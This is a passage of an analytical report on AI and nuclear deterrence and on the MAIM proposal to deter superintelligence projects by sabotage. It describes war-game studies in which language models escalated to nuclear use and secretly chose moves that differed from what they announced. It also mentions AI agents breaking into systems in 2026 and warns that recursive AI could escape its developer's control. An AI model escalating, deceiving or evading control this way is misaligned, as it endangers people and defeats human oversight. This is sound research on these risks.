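AI might detect a submarine by combining several weak signals, such as faint sounds, the disturbance that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and slight wakes visible to radar satellites. Underwater drones could collect more data. Lieber and Press note that the US Navy trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War, without modern AI. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy adds that the United States was never able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, which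 also included missiles on land.

A thought experiment in OpenAI's paper on international security illustrates how faster research could change this. Pruet and colleagues suppose that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress. Before the last of 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the end of that submarine's service life. As a possible mechanism, they suggest that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Nobody has confirmed such a discovery.

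Even after a century of progress in sensing, a country would still have to deploy the sensors at sea. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Some would have to operate where Russia or China could sabotage them. A submarine's defenders can also jam sensors or broadcast recordings of submarines to create false targets. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years.

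Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable. This objection is less reassuring for China, which has fewer submarines and less experience hiding them. But China and Russia can keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. North Korea relies mainly on land-based missiles.

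### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia, China and North Korea also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. Finding these trucks is a more promising task for AI. Satellites and aircraft already collect more images than analysts can examine, and China's parades give developers pictures of its launchers for training image-recognition software.

Finding a truck is only the first step, because it can move before a warhead arrives. If it can drive in any direction, then:

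**area to attack = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)²**

Suppose the launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to recognise it, and a missile from the United States needs another 30 to reach it. The launcher could then be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres. If AI cut the analysis to one minute, the area would shrink to about 1,300 square kilometres, but AI cannot shorten the missile's flight. The launcher could bring the area back above 5,000 square kilometres by driving twice as fast. Roads and terrain would reduce these areas, and a missile fired from nearby would arrive sooner, so a real launcher could be much more exposed. Continuous tracking that redirected a missile in flight would also help the attacker.

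Decoys make the attacker's task harder still, because an imitation truck costs far less than a nuclear warhead and the attacker may have to use a warhead on each one it cannot rule out. Geist, the RAND researcher who expects AI to help deception as well as surveillance, also argues that some of these search problems may require too much computation even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, but he and Lalwani stress that a state can protect its launchers without matching its rival's AI.

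### Shooting down what survives

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, travelling through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. In that time a defender has to detect it, predict its path and hit it. AI could speed up the calculations and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But AI would need reliable data on how the decoys appear on radar, and a rival can hide its decoys or make them behave misleadingly in tests.

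A successful defence against a full Russian attack therefore remains unlikely. If Russia launched 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent, 100 would get through. The defence matters much more after a first strike. If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of an arsenal and the defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent of the original arsenal would get through. That would be 44 warheads from Russia, six from China and fewer than one from North Korea. China's government may therefore see a US missile shield as preparation for an attack, whatever the United States intends.

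Cost and time limit this danger. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence. Winter-Levy mentions $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Rivals would see such a system being built and could respond with more missiles or with weapons that avoid it, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing.

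### Attacking command systems

A government also needs working communications to retaliate. Lalwani says the American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help disable a network like this, but also the hardest to assess with confidence. American models can already find serious flaws in ordinary software.

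An attacker would struggle to know whether its tools would work. It cannot test them on the defender's network without risking discovery, and a model of that network is only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about it. The defender may use different software on different links, old equipment with no digital parts, and bunkers 700 metres underground. Even so, a brief disruption might help the attacker by delaying the order to retaliate while the attacker's missiles were in the air.

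The defender could also mistake a limited intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack. Conventional strikes carry the same risk. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, though both sides then avoided further escalation. Software that quickly recommends targets could include such a base before anyone has considered how the country under attack would react.

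### The danger from adaptation

There are good reasons to doubt that a leader would gamble on a disarming strike. A US president told that AI had located every Chinese warhead would have to decide whether to believe it, and could not rehearse the attack. The United States also did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to disarm the Soviet Union. But a state that fears such a strike would find these reasons less reassuring, because its leaders cannot rely on an American president having doubts.

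*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could overturn the nuclear balance. Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous period could open if AI advanced faster than rivals adapted. Rivals would find it hardest to notice an advance in software that analyses intelligence the United States already has. China would see a new network of undersea sensors but might never learn that an algorithm had found its missile trucks. A state that feared such a breakthrough could also sabotage its rival's AI project.

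AI could do harm even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. A state that fears one may build more warheads, move its launchers more often or let junior officers fire without orders from the capital. Each step makes retaliation more certain but also raises the cost of the competition or the risk of an accident. The TNSR article *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise proposes that beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take with AI in nuclear forces.

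China is already expanding its nuclear arsenal, but AI is at most one possible reason. China's early-warning system and new silos also respond to threats that predate modern AI.

### Who can order retaliation?

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s to retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Winter-Levy describes it as automatic, but according to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), it still relied on a few people. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners had considered removing the officers but decided against it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but there is no good public evidence about whether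 it now uses AI.

A system that can retaliate even after a country's leaders are killed raises *p*, the chance of punishment. It could also make leaders less hasty, since they would not have to fire on an uncertain warning to ensure a response. But a fault or a misreading could start a war with nobody in the capital able to stop it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible by reducing human control.

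North Korea adopted a law in September 2022 that calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers its command system. Its procedures are secret, but the law does not require a computer to make the decision, and officers with orders prepared in advance could carry it out. North Korea has about 60 warheads and a single leader in charge, so it has more reason than Russia to fear losing its arsenal and its leader at once. The killing of Iran's supreme leader on the first day of the 2026 war probably strengthened that fear.

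#### AI in early warning

Computers can influence a nuclear decision without the power to launch weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

AI might reduce such errors by comparing data from several sensors, but real attacks are so rare that even a very good system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. There would be ten false alarms for each real one, so only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. If AI cut false alarms by 90 per cent, half of all alarms would still be false. Developers also have no recordings of a real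 nuclear attack to train the system on.

In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, especially under pressure. He heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons, and describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command. In Kristensen and Korda's calmer account, AI now contributes to many command systems, but analysts assume it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Both accounts rest on limited evidence because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret.

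#### The 2024 statement on human control

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for prudence with other military AI, but in more general terms. The statement was a political commitment with no inspections or penalties, and Russia and North Korea were not part of it.

Neither the US nor China is known to have renounced the Lima statement, but it has not led to detailed rules. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on what human control means or held sustained talks on applying it. A president who approves a launch within minutes, based on an AI warning and AI-written options, would satisfy the statement's wording. The UN General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution specifically on the risks of AI in nuclear command, according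 to Kristensen and Korda. It is not yet clear whether the action plan that Trump and Xi promised in Shenzhen will cover human control.

The statement is still a useful starting point, because neither side has to give up a weapon to keep the promise. Verifying compliance would be much harder than counting silos, because software can change overnight and no government would willingly show a rival how it orders a nuclear strike.

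### Simulated crises played by language models

In an early study of how language models behave as national leaders, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run simulated countries (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old.

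Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, published a more elaborate experiment in February 2026, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were fictional nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions. A side won outright when its lead reached five points. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made them more severe than the model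 intended.

| What Payne measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which a side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield | 95% |
| Games that reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | 76% |
| Times a model reached all-out nuclear war | 3, of which 2 came from the accident rule |
| Nuclear-level actions after which the opponent de-escalated | 25% |
| Times a model chose any of the eight concessions or forms of surrender | 0 |

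GPT-5.2 changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of the eight with one, often by escalating sharply near the end. If deadlines made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so another difference in the scenarios may have caused the change.

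The scoring explains part of the high rate of nuclear use. A model that escalated further gained territory, and the game did not count dead civilians or ruined cities as a separate loss. Some instructions also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. A model that used a tactical nuclear weapon may have been playing well by these rules. But the rules do not explain everything, because when GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

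Small changes in a model's instructions can also alter how much it escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier war game with two simple, non-technical changes and found much less escalation.

The simulations are weak evidence about real leaders. A model has no family or country to lose, and no generals who might refuse an order. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but no model did so in any of Payne's games. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no recent cases against which to check a simulation. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently.

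The experiments are more relevant to models used as advisers. If a planning staff asks a model for options under a deadline, the model's advice may differ from what it gave in tests with less time pressure. Staff who plan to use a model this way would need to test it with deadlines, false alarms and incomplete information, and check whether it ever suggests backing down.

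## Can a state be deterred from building superintelligent AI?

A government that fears what a rival might do with advanced AI can try to protect its own forces or to stop the rival from building the AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on stopping the rival. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate even after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, in the hope that no state will make one.

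Superintelligence in this debate means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. US rules now apply the term to AI in general, but no developer has shown a system that fits the narrower definition. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time Wang ran Scale AI, which sold services to AI developers and the Pentagon.

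### Why a state might attack a rival's AI project

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. It argues that a state with sole access to AI scientists better than any human could develop weapons faster than others could counter them, and that some of those weapons might defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise that the state would use its AI peacefully. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by such a promise from the United States.

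They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming. People would also have little chance to check the work, so the developer might lose control of the result. Both rivals and the developer's allies would therefore have reason to fear the project, whether it succeeded or failed.

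They also argue that powerful states can stop such a project. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips come from a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting a project against all of these threats would take time and money that its developer would rather spend on research.

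A rival could respond in several steps:

| Step | Effect on the project | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Shows how far the project has come; stolen model weights also narrow the gap | The spies misread what they see |
| Covert sabotage | Slows or spoils the training of a model | The developer takes it for a technical fault |
| Open cyberattack | Puts computers out of use | The other side retaliates |
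| Physical attack | Destroys buildings and chips | War |

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that if each side knows its own project is vulnerable, neither will start a bid it expects to lose. They want governments to explain in advance which activities would provoke which response, so that a dispute doesn't escalate straight to missile strikes. They also want states to build large data centres far from cities and to share enough information with one another to rule out a secret bid.

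Despite its name, MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the sabotage would come before the rival achieved dominance, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In the deterrence inequality, **sG − pC < V**, MAIM mainly lowers *s*, the chance that the bid succeeds. They conclude that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever caused the failure. This is only partly right, because a developer that mistakes sabotage for a fault learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate and may try again.

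### The place of export controls

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats chip controls separately from deterrence. It proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track the materials for nuclear bombs, mainly to keep weaker states and terrorists from building or running dangerous models. The United States and China could both support this, just as Washington and Moscow opposed the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

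The United States also uses chip controls to keep China behind, which fits less well with MAIM. The gap between the two sides creates the motive for sabotage, so if the controls widen it, Beijing has more reason to attack American projects. It also has less to lose if Washington responds in kind, because it has fewer advanced data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

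Supporters of the controls can reply that a longer lead would let American developers work more carefully. This would reassure Beijing only if the developers did slow down and Beijing could see that they had.

### What the threat needs in order to work

Four conditions have to hold:

- Both sides recognise the red line, the activity that will bring sabotage.
- The rival notices when a project crosses the line, early enough to act.
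- Sabotage delays the project by enough to matter. If a developer is seven months ahead, an attack that costs it two months leaves it in the lead.
- The developer's government believes that the rival will carry out its threat, and also that the attacks will stop if the project stops.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on timing. A state values dominance at 100 (*G*) and its future without a bid at 30 (*V*). Its project has an 80 per cent chance of success if nobody interferes. Sabotage does damage worth 40 (*C*) and stops the project 80 per cent of the time. The rival needs two months to decide and act, and has the same chance *m* of noticing the project in each month before that. Then:

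**chance of acting in time (p) = 1 − (1 − m)<sup>months to completion − 2</sup>**

**chance that the bid succeeds (s) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.8p)**

| Case | *p* | *s* | sG − pC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project takes 10 months, and *m* is 25% | 0.90 | 0.22 | 22 − 36 = −14 | Holds back |
| The project takes only 3 months | 0.25 | 0.64 | 64 − 10 = 54 | Builds |
| The project takes 10 months but is well hidden, and *m* is 5% | 0.34 | 0.58 | 58 − 13 = 45 | Builds |

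The sabotage is equally powerful in all three cases, but deterrence fails in the last two because the rival would probably notice too late. The example assumes that a rival that notices too late does nothing. A real government might attack in desperation, which would add to the danger without having prevented the bid.

### Would sabotage cost the builder enough?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, assessed the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote one of its main objections, which is that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. The state may therefore decide that it might as well try.

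The objection challenges an assumption in the inequality, which treats a failed bid as costing the state the whole value of peace (*V*) as well as the damage. Suppose instead that a sabotaged state ends up exactly where it would have been if it had never tried. A bid is then worth:

**sG + (1 − s)V**

This is greater than *V* whenever the state values dominance more than peace and has any chance of success. In the first row of the table, the bid would be worth about 46, compared with 30 for holding back, so the state would build. The state would be deterred only if a failed bid left it about 20 worse off than not trying. If the project takes only three months, that figure rises to about 124, more than dominance is worth. With such late detection, the threatened penalty would probably have to be something like a war.

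Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Threats tied to the riskiest methods could push the state towards safer ones, and it would have to spend heavily on protection. If it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would know what it intended and could justify stronger measures. This answers part of the objection, but it also means the strategy's last step may require far more than disabling some computers.

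### Would anyone believe the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, and both sides know what will follow. But AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. If American models become slightly better each month, Beijing will find it hard to say which month's model is intolerable.

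They add that the United States could deter the sabotage itself. Its 2018 nuclear policy said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could also reject MAIM by protecting its data centres, hiding its progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack.

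Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines do not need to be exact. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They propose full automation of AI research as a first red line, which governments could refine through regular talks.

Both pairs of authors therefore cite the same American nuclear threat, which supports the critics at least as much as MAIM's proponents. If a vague threat deters severe cyberattacks on the United States, such a threat may also deter the sabotage that MAIM requires. The example is weak evidence, though, because rivals may have other reasons not to attack the American power grid.

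The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for dominance, and that stopping it would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger. For now, most governments regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

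The claim of self-defence is convincing only if the project would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would, because China has stayed only months behind and might steal the model, and because nuclear forces could probably still retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could make a lead of months decisive, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that it won't.

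Philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum take a middle position in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every mental task. They think sabotage might allow more time to make AI safer, but they see several dangers. If developers learn to protect their computers from hackers, perhaps with AI's help, the milder kinds of sabotage will stop working, leaving only missiles. MAIM also works only if the main governments already believe in it. And states that build AI to police and overpower one another may end up with systems that seek power for themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they do not claim to know whether such a race or MAIM is more dangerous.

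### Would a rival notice in time?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, says that any plan to stop AI by force assumes there will be a stage of progress that outsiders can see and interrupt before smarter-than-human AI exists. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, but the article gives only Abecassis's views.

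Hendrycks and Khoja report that Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They reply that under most projections it would take months to years. The timing matters in the invented example, where the state holds back if its project takes ten months but builds if it takes three. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both estimates are forecasts.

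AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss the signs of a real breakthrough, or misread ordinary activity and sabotage a harmless project. Hendrycks, who edits AI Frontiers, and Khoja replied that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. But MAIM makes false alarms more dangerous, because governments following it would prepare to attack based on what they think they see.

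#### Automated research

Automated research would make a bid for superintelligence faster and harder to recognise. Satellite images cannot show whether a data centre's chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. To find out, outsiders would probably need spies, informants or access to the developer's records. The line between assistance and full automation may also be unclear, because a developer can say that people are still in charge even if they approve each experiment without really checking it.

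Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that AI could remove another clue to a secret programme. Few people can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited them might attract attention. A programme staffed by AI would need fewer of them.

A state might not need a huge data centre to run an AI that can do AI research, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. It could therefore train its first such model openly and then move a copy somewhere less visible, though it would still need many chips to run a large number of copies. A rival that later destroyed the original data centre could not be sure it had destroyed every copy of the model.

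#### Dispersed computing

Developers can also spread training over several sites, and AI companies keep publishing better ways to do this. Slow connections between sites make training less efficient, but each site is smaller and harder to identify. The location checks described earlier could show where chips are, but not that several ordinary-looking sites are training the same model.

As methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. Barnett, who works at MIRI, cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, the slowest rate would cut that to about 3,700 in three years. The fastest would cut it to less than one, though that pace may not last three years. Even at the slowest rate, a rival that watches only the largest data centers would eventually miss projects as capable as today's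 largest.

Stronger security would make detection even harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that for the threat of sabotage to work, AI projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to spy on and sabotage. That would be difficult to arrange, because a company that fixes the weaknesses criminals might use will probably shut out some foreign intelligence services too.

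### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The war with Iran included physical attacks on data centres. In early March 2026 Amazon reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings, cut power and disabled cloud services in the region, and water used to put out fires caused further damage.

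The strikes show that a state can disable a large commercial data centre without advanced weapons. They also suggest that the United States took a risk in July 2026 when it made it easier to send AI chips to the Emirates, which are within range of Iranian drones and missiles. If the largest AI projects move there, they will be easier for Iran to attack than similar projects in Virginia or Texas.

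But these were ordinary cloud facilities, and there is no public evidence that the attacks delayed the training of any leading model. Customers with copies of their data elsewhere could move their work to other regions, and a developer with spare chips and a second copy of its model might do the same. Iran was also already at war with the United States, so it did not have to decide whether to risk starting a war by attacking a data centre. The strikes are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable to physical attack, but little evidence of whether China or the United States would attack one in peacetime.

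### Why the scheme suits the United States and China better

The word "mutual" describes the United States and China fairly well. Each has advanced AI projects to lose and the means to damage the other's. Both also have nuclear weapons, which give them a reason to keep any attack limited but also make threats to attack less credible.

Iran and North Korea have no comparable project that the United States could threaten. They could still try to attack American data centres, and Washington would have to punish them in some other way. If either country did start a dangerous AI project, American sabotage would be prevention by a much stronger state. Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran eight months later, so one attack did not resolve the dispute even against a weaker opponent.

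For such states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely mainly on keeping chips and model weights out of reach. Russia is an awkward case because it could threaten other countries' AI projects with its capable hackers and very large nuclear arsenal, but has little advanced AI of its own to lose.

### A negotiated limit

Governments could instead agree not to build the most dangerous systems. Barnett's version, based on an earlier MIRI proposal, has five main parts:

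- States ban training runs above a set amount of computing.
- They move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres.
- Devices and inspectors check that nobody uses those chips for banned training.
- Governments track new chips from the factory.
- They restrict research that would make the computing limit useless, such as better methods of dispersed training.

People could keep using existing models, so they would give up less under the agreement. Barnett thinks the limit must come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because no state could prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy. He thinks the agreement would probably center on the United States and China, since each could bring in its allies.

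Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show what an agreement could change. The first version reflects the usual argument for racing: each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the second, racing has greater downsides and winning is worth less. Each pair of figures gives the results for state A and then state B.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
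| Only A races | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the second version, a state gains nothing by racing if it expects the other to hold back, but it still does better by racing if it expects the other to race, since it gets 1 instead of 0. Inspections could therefore make a large difference by giving each side reason to trust the other's restraint. According to the paper, only the order of the figures matters. A government convinced that AI will bring dominance would think the first version still applies.

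Inspectors enforcing an agreement would face some of the same problems as MAIM, including hidden chips, dispersed training and automated research. Barnett accepts that states might have to use force to uphold the limit in extreme cases. But inspectors would have the right to enter buildings and ask questions, while spies have to guess from outside. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low under an agreed halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and both researchers work for an institute that campaigns for a halt.

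Hendrycks and Khoja are open to agreements, but they argue that states will accept inspections only when the alternative is sabotage, so the threat of sabotage has to come first. The Cold War offers some support, since Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties while each could still destroy the other. But both already had nuclear arsenals they could count, and neither had to stop developing a technology that much of its civilian economy depended on.

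### The case against arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would cheat on an AI arms control agreement, while American courts and officials would make the United States comply. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They also think China favours international limits because it is behind and a general slowdown would help it catch up.

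Their technical objection is that inspectors cannot count AI the way they count weapons. The same model can write a legal brief and then help with a cyberattack, without any visible change to the computers. They recommend that the United States deny chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access to all four rival states and develop its own AI as fast as possible.

The warning about cheating is serious, because one hidden project might be enough to defeat an AI agreement, whereas a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the Cold War balance. But the technical objection is hard to reconcile with their proposal. They say computing power is not suitable for inspections or ceilings, yet they want governments to control access to it worldwide. Officials who can find and track chips to enforce an export ban could use much of the same information to verify a limit. The controls they propose would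 not last indefinitely either, since they cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last five to ten years.

Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies, and the article calls for policies that would favour American and allied industry. According to a footnote, Claude largely wrote the section on the current state of AI, which contains the technical objection, based on a conversation with one of the authors.

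### Making a rival's lead easier to survive

Some RAND researchers reject the choice between sabotage and a full agreement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the whole system of AI development more resilient, so that conflict is less tempting and American progress can continue.

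Resilience is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. A country that could absorb an attack on its data centres would give rivals less reason to try one. If it could also survive a period in which a rival had better AI, it would have less reason to attack the rival's project on uncertain evidence. But resilience would not help much if a developer lost control of a superintelligent system, because that system could threaten every country, including those prepared for a rival's lead.

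## Why is it harder to deter a state that oversees its AI loosely?

A threat of retaliation deters an attack by influencing the people who would have to order it. This assumes that a government chooses whether to attack. AI agents, models that act on computers with little supervision, weaken that assumption. In 2026, several agents broke into other organisations' systems, although no government is known to have ordered it.

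The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved American companies, although Americans often see loose oversight of AI as a problem with authoritarian rivals. Many of the officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that such governments would use AI without democratic accountability. Their concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how China, Russia, Iran or North Korea supervises its AI.

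### Five parts of oversight

Outsiders can check some parts of a country's oversight of AI:

- Legal limits are published rules that forbid or restrict a use of AI.
- Testing before use shows how a system behaves before anyone relies on it.
- Human authorisation means that a particular person must approve certain actions.
- Records show afterwards what a system did and who approved it.
- Outside scrutiny comes from courts, legislatures, journalists or independent experts who can examine a system and object to it.

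| | United States | China | Russia | Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | A detailed directive on autonomous weapons; few federal laws on commercial models | Detailed rules for public AI services; little published on military AI | A general military policy | Almost nothing published |
| Testing | Required for autonomous weapons; voluntary for most commercial models | Required for public chatbots; military practice unknown | Much of it happens in combat | Unknown |
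| Human authorisation | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Official support, but no public procedure | Official support, but some drones may operate alone | Unknown |
| Records | Extensive, though often secret | Network operators must keep logs; military practice unknown | Large collections of battlefield data | Unknown |
| Outside scrutiny | Congress, courts and the press | A strong regulator, but no independent courts or press | Very little | Very little |

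China regulates commercial AI more closely than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the Chinese public a generative model that could influence opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. But much of this testing concerns political content, so a model could pass and still be able to break into a network. The rules also exempt models that an organisation doesn't offer to the public, such as military systems and a laboratory's internal agents.

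The United States has published more about its weapons. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the "appropriate" human judgment it calls for does not always mean that a person approves each strike. Donald Trump also revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which, according to Grantland and colleagues, had directed federal agencies to test models rigorously. The Pentagon now has an "AI-first" policy that extends from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

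By 2025, Russia was collecting large amounts of data from drone video, strike results and the performance of individual operators, according to Grantland and colleagues. It uses these records to improve its tactics, but there is no sign that outsiders can use them to investigate a mistake.

The evidence on military practice is weakest for Iran and North Korea, but it is poor for China too. Grantland and colleagues quote a Brookings Institution assessment that outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how far China has fielded more autonomous weapons. A state that publishes no rules may still control its AI tightly. North Korea, for example, might let only a few trusted officers use AI and supervise them closely.

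### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The United States had its own dispute over military AI oversight in 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

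| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | Anthropic refuses to drop the two limits |
| 3 March | The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 27 August | A judge in California strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
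| 18 November | The government asks the court to refuse |

The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The California judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, but the Washington judges attributed the government's action to the failed contract negotiations.

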